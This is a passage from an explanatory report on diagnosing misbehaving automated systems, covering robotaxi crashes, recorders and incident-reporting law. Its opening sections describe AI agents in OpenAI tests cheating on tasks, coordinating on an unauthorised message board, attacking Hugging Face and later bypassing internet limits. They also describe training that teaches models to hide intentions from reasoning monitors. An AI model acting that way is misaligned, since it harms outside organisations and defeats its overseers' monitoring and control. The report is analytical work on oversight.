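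There is good evidence for the first condition. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The evidence for the second condition is that agents were more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Both findings are correlations, and a cleaner test would give the same agents solvable versions of the same tasks.

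To find out where the tendency came from, OpenAI used other models to review the written reasoning from millions of past runs. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original and copied it, and the scoring system rewarded the result. This sort of cheating became more common over the training runs behind the research model. In the run that OpenAI charted, attempts to probe the surrounding systems also became more common. Agents sent each other unauthorised messages about as often as before, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, increased sharply.

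The word "outlier" does not fit these trends well. The combination of conditions in July may have been rare, but training had been strengthening the behaviour for weeks. OpenAI also says that the agents that started the July board came from a model it had trained while the earlier board was in use. The essay *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that this created a feedback loop, in which models learned misbehaviour from an environment shaped by other misbehaving agents. That is consistent with OpenAI's account, but nobody has shown it by training a model without the board. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the terms of their inquiry.

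The two reports also disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many agents had already worked out how to produce the answer code for their task, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject an improperly obtained answer, a check that OpenAI did not run.

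If Wijk and colleagues are right, a mistaken assumption was one of the causes of the attack. An agent that simply submitted its improper answer would have cheated on a test but harmed nobody. No investigator could have guessed that assumption from the agents' actions, which is the best reason in this case to read a model's stated reasoning. The explanation also affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would not stop agents that are trying to understand the scorer. Removing the impossible tasks would help under either explanation.

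In their reasoning, agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but they went ahead, partly to help the others. Of the agents already active on the board some hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in. At least one agent refused after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious, according to a passage quoted in a discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. Most of the agents were copies of one model, so their behaviour must have depended on chance and on what each had read and done beforehand, as well as on what the model had learned.

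The roughly 1,300 logs were too long for anyone to read in full, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and used about $400,000 of computing credit. The copies overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The results also depended on the definition used. A strict search found that at least 20 per cent of agents had shown interest in tampering with their own logs, while looser searches found about 50 per cent.

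#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's changes follow its diagnosis fairly closely. It has isolated its test environments more strictly and extended automatic monitoring of reasoning to the training and testing of its most capable models. Staff who receive an alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It is also adding rewards that discourage such behaviour in training, and setting thresholds at which staff must intervene.

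The claim about the alert is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing. But like Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash with newer software, it concerns a case that was already known.

#### What recurred in September

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run again got past the limits on its internet access, this time to query an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other tool-related training, testing and use of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), linked the pause to incidents during the summer instead.

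A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

So the August measures had not removed the behaviour. OpenAI stopped much more of its work after one query to a chatbot than it had after the July attack, although the query did far less harm. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the September model had learned the behaviour in the same way. The model may have come from a training run whose rewards OpenAI had not yet changed, or the diagnosis may have been incomplete.

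Other evidence suggests that the cause is not limited to one model or company. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These companies train their models separately but in similar ways, so a fix to one model's parameters may leave the common cause in place.

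### What each kind of fix leaves behind

Operators of AI models have four main remedies, and they need different amounts of diagnosis:

| Fix | What engineers must know first | How the behaviour can survive |
|---|---|---|
| A *filter* that blocks certain requests, answers or actions | What the behaviour looks like | The model keeps attempting it, sometimes in a form the filter doesn't recognise |
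| An *instruction* in the system prompt | A wording that works in tests | It returns when the instruction is missing |
| *Retraining* | Which examples or rewards to change | It stops only in situations that resemble the new training |
| *Withdrawal* of the version | Which version has the fault | The next version learns it again from the same rewards |

Filters and instructions can be very effective. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems it should leave alone during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by more than 99 per cent when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the logs OpenAI tried it on. These results were preliminary, and the first experiment changed the prompt and the software together,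 so it doesn't show which helped.

They show that an operator can suppress a learned behaviour without understanding it. That may be enough for a while for a company whose customers always use the model with these protections. But the model's parameters are unchanged, and the behaviour appeared in the July tests, for which OpenAI had switched such protections off.

Retraining is the only one of the four that changes what the model has learned, so it depends most on the diagnosis. It can also teach a model to misbehave less visibly. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues built models that behaved badly only when a particular trigger appeared. Training against this behaviour could make a model better at recognising the real trigger, so that it appeared safe in tests without it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025),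 Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a model strongly penalised for stating an intention to cheat in its written reasoning kept cheating but stopped stating the intention. An operator that trains on the alerts from its reasoning monitor may therefore make the monitor ineffective and lose the best evidence for the next diagnosis.

Withdrawing a model needs the least diagnosis and works quickly, as it did with GPT-4o, but the withdrawal has to cover anything derived from that model. Developers often train one model on another's output, so a behaviour can outlast the model where it first appeared. This is presumably why OpenAI stopped work on derived models in July.

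To find out whether any of these fixes has removed a behaviour, engineers have to test the model without the filters and instructions, in situations unlike those in its training. ExploitGym was such a test, and the agents attacked Hugging Face during it.

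## Recorded data and independent investigation

Engineers can find out why a machine misbehaved only if it stored the right data and they can access it. Exponent could time events in the Cruise crash to within hundredths of a second because the car had logged its own speed, detections and predictions. But Cruise held those logs, and regulators at first knew only what the company showed them.

### What recorders store

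Most new cars have an *event data recorder* (EDR), usually part of the airbag computer, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. UN rules also require a *data storage system for automated driving* (DSSAD) in cars that drive themselves. This requirement first appeared in UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane. UN News (2026) reported that governments adopted broader rules in June 2026 that require a DSSAD in automated vehicles generally. These include Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The United States does not apply UN regulations of this kind, but SAE International, an engineering body, publishes a voluntary standard, J3197.

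| Recorder | What it stores | How much it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| EDR (US rule) | Speed, accelerator, brakes, seat belts and airbags | 5 seconds before a crash, or 20 under a rule NHTSA adopted in December 2024 |
| DSSAD (Regulation 157) | The time of each change of control, emergency manoeuvre, collision or severe failure, and the software version | A suggested 2,500 entries, or about six months of use |
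| DSSAD (Regulation 185) | Similar events, plus detailed readings and images around a trigger | For images, 7 seconds either side of the trigger, as proposed |
| SAE J3197 logger | A minimum set of data on what the driving system sensed and did | The period around an event that meets a set threshold |
| Flight data recorder | Pilots' inputs, control surfaces, engines and much else | 25 hours |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Voices and other sounds | 2 hours, or 25 on newer aircraft |
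| Ethical black box (proposed for robots) | Sensor readings, internal states and decisions | No legal minimum |

An EDR mostly shows what the car and its driver did. It can also help show whether one car was broken, because UN Regulation 160 requires the recorder to note when a sensor it relies on has failed. But it may miss a collision with a pedestrian, because EDRs typically record only crashes severe enough to set off the airbags (Chen and Hynd, 2025, *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*). The US rule requires a recording when the car's speed changes by about 5 mph within 0.15 seconds. A 1,900 kg car that hits a 70 kg person at 18.6 mph, the speed of the Cruise car, loses less than 1 mph from the impact itself.

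The DSSAD is better at showing who was driving. Chen and Hynd note that in Britain this can decide whether the company behind the driving system is legally liable. The UN group that designed the recorder had a more ambitious aim, to provide data that can "establish the cause of any crash" (Doherty 2021, *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*). Time-stamped entries alone would not have done that for Cruise. They would have shown that the software was in control, detected a collision and began to pull over, but not that it had mistaken a frontal impact for one from the side.

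Images help more. A recording of the seven seconds before and after the Cruise impact would have shown the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, the Cruise car stopping, and most of the drag, which ended 8.8 seconds after the impact. An investigator would have known at once that the car had moved off with someone underneath it, but not why, unless the other readings included how the software classified the impact.

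SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) justifies the standard by noting that the driving system may be the only witness to a collision. A related SAE industry guide, *AVSC Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicles*, lists 39 items to record about what the system "saw" and "did". Between those two steps, the software predicts what others will do and chooses a response, and the most useful evidence in both the Tempe and San Francisco crashes came from that stage. Uber's logs contained the software's changing classifications of Elaine Herzberg, and Cruise's showed that the software had mistakenly classified the collision as a side impact. Any recorder meant to support diagnosis should store these intermediate results.

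A recorder triggered only by a collision, an emergency manoeuvre or a failure may also save nothing when a Waymo drives smoothly past a stopped school bus. Designers have to choose the triggers before they know what faults the fleet will have. They could record everything instead, but at a hypothetical rate of one terabyte an hour per car, 3,000 cars driving 15 hours a day would produce 45,000 terabytes daily.

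Flight recorders cover whole flights and don't need a trigger. The voice recorder can also show why pilots acted, because it captures them discussing what they think is happening, but neither it nor the data recorder shows why software acted. After the JetBlue flight, the data pointed to one flight-control computer but could not show whether a particle had changed a bit inside it.

### A black box for robots

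*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), by the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka, proposes that every robot carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously store what the robot sensed and its relevant internal states, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident. Winfield and Jirotka call the box "ethical" because they consider it essential for holding anyone responsible.

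A recorder that logs the robot's decisions would be the best kind for diagnosis, provided people can read what it records. A robot that follows written rules can log which rule it applied. If a neural network made the decision, the recorder can store the network's internal activity, but engineers may not know what that activity means. In that case, the most valuable records are the complete inputs, the exact software version and any random numbers the program used. With these, engineers can rerun the event and change one thing at a time.

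Winfield also helped to write IEEE 7001, a voluntary engineering standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A maker can therefore aim for a high level for investigators and a lower one for the public. One of the levels for users requires that the machine be able to explain its latest action on request. Such explanations are convenient but weak evidence of what caused the action, as the experiments with hidden hints in language models' test questions showed.

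Jirotka and Winfield's RoboTIPS project developed mock accident investigations in which volunteers play the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators. In one scenario, an elderly woman lies injured on the floor at home and her care robot has not raised the alarm. The project's *Robot Accident Investigation* treats the robot's log as one of several sources of evidence, along with interviews.

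In a staged accident involving a fall, the log might show that the robot was in another room and never registered the fall. Investigators would still have to ask people whether a carer had shut the door, or had turned the alarm down after too many false calls. But a staged accident can't show how often a black box would settle a real case, because the organisers choose both the cause and the data.

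### Who investigates

The maker usually investigates first. It has the logs and knows the software. Waymo's engineers found a cause of the school-bus behaviour within weeks, which outsiders could hardly have done. However, the maker also has the most to lose from an unfavourable finding.

A maker can hire an outside firm to make the inquiry more credible, as Cruise did with the law firm Quinn Emanuel. According to the report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission, the firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. But it did not interview the regulators who said Cruise had misled them, and it could not establish which video the company had shown to California's DMV.

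The law professor Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. He also points out that the technical analysis by Exponent, which he describes as known for working with defendants, is so heavily redacted that even the number of exterior camera views is missing. Koopman adds that both firms left safety engineering practices outside their scope. The two reports therefore explain a great deal about the crash and what Cruise said about it, but less about how Cruise came to put this design on the road.

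NHTSA, the defect regulator, can demand records and press for a recall, so it has the most direct influence on a fleet's software. But it mainly investigates whether the vehicle has a defect, and may give staffing and procedures little attention. It also relies on manufacturers to search their own servers properly.

An independent body such as the NTSB can look at the whole system, as it did in Tempe. It can subpoena evidence but can't order a recall or ground a fleet, and issues recommendations instead. It also needs the maker's help to interpret the data, so it lets the companies involved take part under its direction. This arrangement can fail, as it did in 2018, when the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after the company published its own account of the evidence.

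### The aviation model and the UK's inspectors

Independent investigation in aviation follows Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, an agreement administered by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to assign blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, through an authority independent of the regulator. Countries that registered, designed or built the aircraft can send representatives, and the manufacturer can advise them. French investigators took part in the inquiry into the JetBlue flight under these rules.

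The argument for separating safety investigations from blame is that people give fuller accounts when investigators aren't trying to punish them. An engineer who doubted a software release can help an inquiry by saying so, but may stay silent if the admission could be used in a lawsuit. An injured person still needs a court to decide who should pay, so court cases run alongside safety investigations.

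Independent investigations often take a year or more. Annex 13 sets a target of 12 months for the final report, and the NTSB took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash. Few operators could leave a fault in service for that long. Investigators can recommend urgent measures at any point, but their final report is more useful for checking a fix than for choosing one. If the report identifies a condition that the operator's quick fix missed, the operator can still correct that condition.

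The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies much of this model to the road. It lets the government appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles, with powers to enter premises and obtain evidence. Their purpose is to identify, understand and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. Nobody can yet judge how well this works, because the government said in 2025 that it planned to have the Act fully in operation in the second half of 2027.

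The inspectors will also depend on the data the vehicles store. Chen and Hynd prepared a list of data for the UN's DSSAD rules on behalf of the UK government, and describe it as groundwork for British investigations. They asked collision investigators which data were essential and which were only desirable, then tested the list against imagined incidents. This order is sensible because it starts from the questions an investigator will ask.

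### What Cruise told its regulators

According to the Quinn Emanuel report, more than 100 people at Cruise knew by the morning after the 2023 crash that the company's car had dragged the pedestrian. Staff briefed the San Francisco mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV that day. They planned to play the full 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", and did not mention the dragging. Internet problems probably kept officials in the three meetings from seeing the video fully and clearly.

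According to Luu, the city's police, fire and transport officials watched the same video without interruptions that afternoon and asked about the drag. So the approach could work, but only if the connection didn't fail and a viewer noticed the drag.

Cruise also sent NHTSA the full video, but its written report to the agency less than an hour later left out the drag. A second report on 11 October also omitted it, because nobody had told the paralegal who filed the report to add it. The DMV received the full video on 13 October, ten days after the briefing. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said it had learned of the drag from another agency.

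Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had meant to disclose the drag by playing the video, and blamed the failure to disclose it on poor leadership, misjudgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Federal prosecutors took a harder view, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The omission affected safety as well as the company's reputation. An official who knew only about the first impact would have had no reason to question the pullover, which every car in the fleet could repeat. A regulator can't judge whether a fleet should keep running if the operator leaves out the part of the incident that its software caused most directly.

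### Benavides v. Tesla

Cruise had the video and failed to explain it, whereas Tesla said for years that it did not have the data from a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot when he bent down to look for his phone. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

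The car packaged its camera and other data into a "collision snapshot" and sent it to Tesla moments after the crash. It then automatically marked its own copy for deletion, according to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. A Tesla engineer testified that somebody had probably taken action to delete the company's copy too.

The plaintiffs requested the data in May 2023. Tesla said it searched its servers by the two identifiers it normally uses, one for the car's computer and one for the trip, and found nothing. It concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computer from the Florida Highway Patrol, and their experts recovered the whole snapshot, along with proof that Tesla had received it.

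*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes Tesla's failure as negligent. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that the company had withheld or destroyed data on purpose. She refused to decide the case against Tesla on that ground, but ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data. The plaintiffs' lawyers still maintain that the failure was intentional.

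The snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 mph, it would cover those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The snapshot also showed the software planning a path straight through the parked vehicle. Both sides used the resulting video at trial. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and the plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned him. The recording did not establish why the software planned a path through something it had detected.

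In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal crash and ordered it to pay $243 million. Tesla asked for a new trial and called the dispute over the data irrelevant. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that the judge had upheld the verdict. Tesla appealed. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported on 9 November that the company was urging the appeal court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness had caused the crash. The appeal was still undecided then.

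The lawsuit uncovered evidence that the police investigation had missed, but it took five and a half years from the crash. Much of that evidence became public only because the case went to trial. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million, and the plaintiffs say they turned down a confidential settlement. An operator who has to decide next week what to do about a fleet can't rely on a lawsuit for evidence. The hacker who found the snapshot told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data after a similar crash today.

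### What a quick fix does to the evidence

Tesla once proposed switching on the crashed car's computer to see what it held. The hacker objected, and a forensic engineer for the plaintiffs testified that starting it could launch automatic processes, including software updates, on the device that held the snapshot. A fleet-wide fix creates the same risk for any unit that investigators haven't yet examined. If a car involved in an incident installs the new software overnight, the update may overwrite temporary files, settings and the software version that misbehaved.

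Makers normally keep copies of released software and can reinstall an old version on a test computer. But they can't recreate everything specific to the machine that misbehaved, such as a camera's calibration or what was in its memory. Some of this is lost even without an update, because a computer loses the contents of its working memory when the power goes off. JetBlue's technicians replaced a suspect flight-control computer instead of loading new software onto it, so the manufacturer could still examine the original, although a flipped bit in working memory would already have been lost.

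Engineers also need to know which software version each machine was running at the time of an incident, as when Waymo cars in Austin passed school buses during a 12-day software update. Regulation 157 requires every recorded event to include the software version.

Evidence can also be lost because nobody stops routine deletion. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the crew landed safely. Nobody cut power to the cockpit voice recorder in time, so it overwrote the two hours of audio that included the accident.

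For a fleet, the logs of earlier, unnoticed incidents may matter as much as those of the incident that raised the alarm. Atlanta's schools reported Waymo cars passing buses from May 2025, but NHTSA did not open its investigation until 17 October. If an operator deleted detailed logs after 90 days, all those from before 19 July would have been gone by then. Engineers might then have blamed the August release for the whole problem, because they had few or no earlier cases for comparison. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* requires makers in Britain to state how long a DSSAD keeps its data, so investigators at least know how quickly they have to act.

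The operator can preserve the evidence without delaying a fix for the rest of the fleet. It can hold back the unit involved, copy its storage before anyone restarts it, archive the old software and suspend deletion of related logs across the fleet. For most incidents this should take hours or days, far less time than a diagnosis. But the operator has to act as soon as the first report arrives, when the event may still look trivial.

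## What operators must report, to whom and how soon

A regulator can question a company's response to an incident only if it knows about the incident. A company's duty to report incidents depends on the kind of machine. Most reporting duties come from laws that governments wrote for cars with drivers, piloted aircraft, factory equipment or medical devices.

The table lists the main duties as of late November 2026. All are binding law, either now or from the date shown, except those marked "voluntary".

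| Machine and place | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Must it give a cause? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car, US: serious crash | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a collision with someone outside a car | 5 days after the company hears of it | NHTSA | No | Yes, with redactions |
| Driverless car, US: minor crash | Property damage, with some exceptions | 15th of the next month | NHTSA | No | Yes, with redactions |
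| Any road vehicle, US: defect | The maker decides there is a safety defect | 5 working days | NHTSA | The form has a box, which makers can leave empty | Yes |
| Driverless car, California | A police notice of a traffic violation | 72 hours | DMV | No | Unclear |
| Fully automated car, EU | Safety-critical occurrences, including some without a crash | One month if a remedy is needed, plus a yearly report | Approval authorities | Not as such | No |
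| Automated car on a road trial, China | Death, serious injury or a wrecked vehicle | 24 hours, with an analysis later | Local authorities | Yes, in the analysis | No |
| Aircraft, EU | Listed safety occurrences, with or without harm | 72 hours, with analysis at 30 days and about three months | Aviation authority | Yes, in the analysis | No |
| Aircraft, US | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Immediately | NTSB | No | The NTSB publishes its findings |
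| Small drone, US | Serious injury, or over $500 of damage to other property | 10 days | FAA | No | Not routinely |
| Workplace robot, US | Death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 8 hours for a death, otherwise 24 | Workplace safety agency (OSHA) | A brief description | Partly |
| Home robot, EU | An accident causing death or serious harm to health | Without undue delay | National authority | The circumstances, if known | No |
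| Medical robot, US | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent | FDA (Food and Drug Administration) | The maker must evaluate it | Yes, with redactions |
| High-risk AI system, EU (from December 2027) | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | National authority | An investigation must follow | No |
| Most capable AI models, EU | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | EU AI Office | Under the voluntary code | No |
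| Most capable AI models, California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | No | Anonymous yearly summary |
| Most capable AI models, New York (from January 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours | State oversight office | No | No |

### US crash reports

NHTSA collects crash reports under a standing general order that it first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), binds only the companies it names, currently 106. These companies must report a crash on a public road if their automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. The order also covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises, but only for serious crashes.

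A crash means a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company's vehicle can be involved in a crash without hitting anything, as when a robotaxi brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide. When the damage is probably $1,000 or less and nobody is hurt, the company reports only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck something. It therefore doesn't have to report every small bump from behind while its vehicle was standing still.

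The five days begin when the company receives "notice", which can be an unverified allegation from any source, including a news story. If the company later learns something materially new about a serious crash, it must update its report by the middle of the following month. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports of the San Francisco crash.

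NHTSA estimates in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that each report takes two hours of work, with one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and an information manager. It expects about 5,400 reports a year on automated driving and 3,700 on driver assistance. Two hours is too little time to diagnose a software fault, and the agency uses the reports only to decide where to look further. It also expects companies to update 4 per cent of their serious-crash reports on automated driving, so the first report on a crash will usually be the only one filed under the order.

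### US defect reports

A recall begins when the maker or NHTSA determines that a defect is related to safety. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports*, the federal rule called Part 573, then gives the maker five working days to report the defect. The first report must identify the maker and the vehicles and describe the defect. The maker can send the rest of the information once it is available.

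Makers have disputed this deadline for more than 50 years. In *FMVSR Interpretation*, Carter (1971) replied for NHTSA to the truck maker International Harvester, which wanted 15 days instead of the five working days that still apply.

The five-day reporting limit matters less than the time a company takes to decide on a recall, which the limit doesn't cover. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the flooded-road recall on Friday 24 April 2026, and NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) dates the company's report to the following Friday, five working days later. (The published version has a later date, presumably because Waymo amended it.) But the board decided on the school-bus recall 71 days after the first event that Waymo attributes to the defect, and on the construction-zone recall 58 days after the first event in its chronology. US courts have held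 that a maker can't avoid the duty to report by declining to reach a conclusion, but a regulator has trouble proving from outside that a company should have reached one sooner.

Reporting the cause of a defect is close to optional. Waymo left the box for it empty in both the school-bus and construction-zone reports. The school-bus report's description of the defect does partly explain the behaviour, but the construction-zone description only lists two possible errors without explaining how either arose.

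NHTSA has been stricter about remedies than about causes. Waymo left both blank in its report on the flooded-road recall. In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA demanded an amended report with the remedy but did not mention the cause.

### California's wider rules

California has long required companies to report collisions during tests of automated cars to the DMV within 10 days. It has since extended reporting beyond collisions, and the DMV's proposals for the rules it adopted in April 2026 included reports of system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking.

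Because police have nobody to ticket in an empty car, a separate California law has, since July 2026, let an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law issue a notice to the company, which must then send it to the DMV. Few reporting duties anywhere are triggered by bad driving alone, but this one requires an officer to see the violation. In Austin, no bus driver had reported a Waymo before the school district checked its own cameras, and a California officer would also have to be near the bus at the right moment.

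The federal regulator, NHTSA, says its policy is to replace an "onerous patchwork" of state requirements with consistent national ones. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) quotes a letter of 22 July 2026 in which the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for a voluntary national pilot programme that could override state law, as well as mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing. If Congress removed California's reporting duties without putting similar triggers into federal law, regulators would receive fewer reports of cars that misbehave without hitting anything.

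### Europe, the UK and China

EU rules for fully automated vehicles, in force since 2022, require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service. Manufacturers have one month to report any safety-critical occurrence that needs a remedy, and they must also send a broader report every year. Some of these occurrences don't involve a collision, such as a car operating outside its approved conditions.

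UN regulations treat driver assistance similarly. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, quotes UN Regulation 171. The rule requires manufacturers to notify the approval authority "as soon as practical" of any safety-critical occurrence they become aware of, if the system was on within the previous five seconds. The broader UN regulations of June 2026 also include in-service monitoring and reporting. UN regulations normally take effect at least half a year after adoption, so these have not yet produced any reports.

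In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it an offence for companies to withhold safety information or give false safety information in certain dealings with the government. Reporting deadlines depend on regulations under the Act, which is not yet fully in force.

China's national rules for road trials are among the few for cars that require companies to explain a crash. A company must report a crash within 24 hours if it kills or seriously injures someone or wrecks a vehicle. It must then submit a written analysis, including the cause, within five working days of the police deciding who was responsible. Under a February 2025 notice from Chinese regulators, carmakers must also file any over-the-air software update with the industry ministry before releasing it, and they may not use updates to conceal a defect.

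### Aircraft and drones

Aviation law requires reports of much smaller events. EU Regulation 376/2014 covers a long list of occurrences that endanger an aircraft, or would if nobody corrected them, whether or not anyone is hurt. Staff have 72 hours to report to their organisation, which then has another 72 hours to tell the aviation authority. If the organisation finds a real or potential safety risk, it must send a preliminary analysis within 30 days and a final one, in principle, within three months. The authority keeps individual reports confidential, and the law limits how employers and states can use them to punish the people who filed them.

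In the United States, an airline must immediately notify the NTSB of an accident or of certain serious incidents, including a flight control malfunction. It must therefore report an aircraft that pitches down on its own, even if no one is hurt. A manufacturer must tell the FAA within 24 hours of determining that one of its products has had any of a list of dangerous failures.

US aviation also has a voluntary reporting scheme for near misses. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, collects confidential reports from crews, controllers and mechanics. The FAA waives some penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within 10 days. Nothing similar exists for engineers or remote assistants at robotaxi companies.

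The rules for small drones are much looser. A US operator does not have to tell the FAA about a drone that flies off by itself and lands in an empty field. In the EU, operators of the simplest drones have to report an incident only if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if a crewed aircraft is involved.

### Robots in workplaces, homes and hospitals

Neither the US nor the EU appears to have a reporting scheme specifically for robots. If an industrial or humanoid robot injures a worker in the United States, the employer reports the injury under the same rule as a fall from a ladder. The robot's maker has no duty under that rule, and the employer does not have to report a malfunction that injures no one, such as a robot swinging its arm into an empty aisle.

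This suits a machine that behaves differently in every factory, but not a fleet. Suppose 50 employers use the same model of humanoid robot, and after a software update the robots drop heavy boxes at five of them. If two workers go to hospital, OSHA receives two reports from two companies, possibly in different states, and neither report has to include the software version. The maker may be the only one able to connect these reports with the three drops that hurt nobody.

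ISO 10218, the main technical standard for industrial robots, got a new edition in 2025 and covers design, installation and safeguards. It is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it, and it doesn't require anyone to report incidents to a regulator. The EU's Machinery Regulation is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. A maker who has reason to think that a machine breaks the rules will have to correct it and, if it is dangerous, inform the authorities immediately. This duty is closer to defect reporting than incident reporting, because it begins with what the maker believes about the product.

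Consumer law covers home robots. US makers must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a substantial hazard, and can take up to 10 working days to investigate whether they have such information.

Medical robots have the strictest reporting rules of the three groups, and the most useful ones for diagnosis. In the US, the maker of a surgical robot must report a malfunction to the FDA if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury, even if the patient was unharmed. The maker must also investigate each event, evaluate its cause and explain why any information is missing from the report. A maker who corrects a device to reduce a risk to health generally must tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting the correction, and a software update can be a correction.

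Such a rule would have changed what NHTSA knew about Waymo's cars and school buses. Waymo began installing its hotfix on 5 November 2025, so the ten-working-day deadline would have fallen on about 20 November, nearly three weeks before the recall report.

### AI models

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of *high-risk* AI systems to report serious incidents. High-risk systems include those used in hiring or to control critical infrastructure. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Robotaxis and aircraft stay under their own sectors' rules.

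These duties were due to begin in August 2026. A later EU law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so in practice its duties are delayed too.

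Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, already have a binding duty. The Act requires them to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives this phrase a meaning:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
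- 10 days for a death
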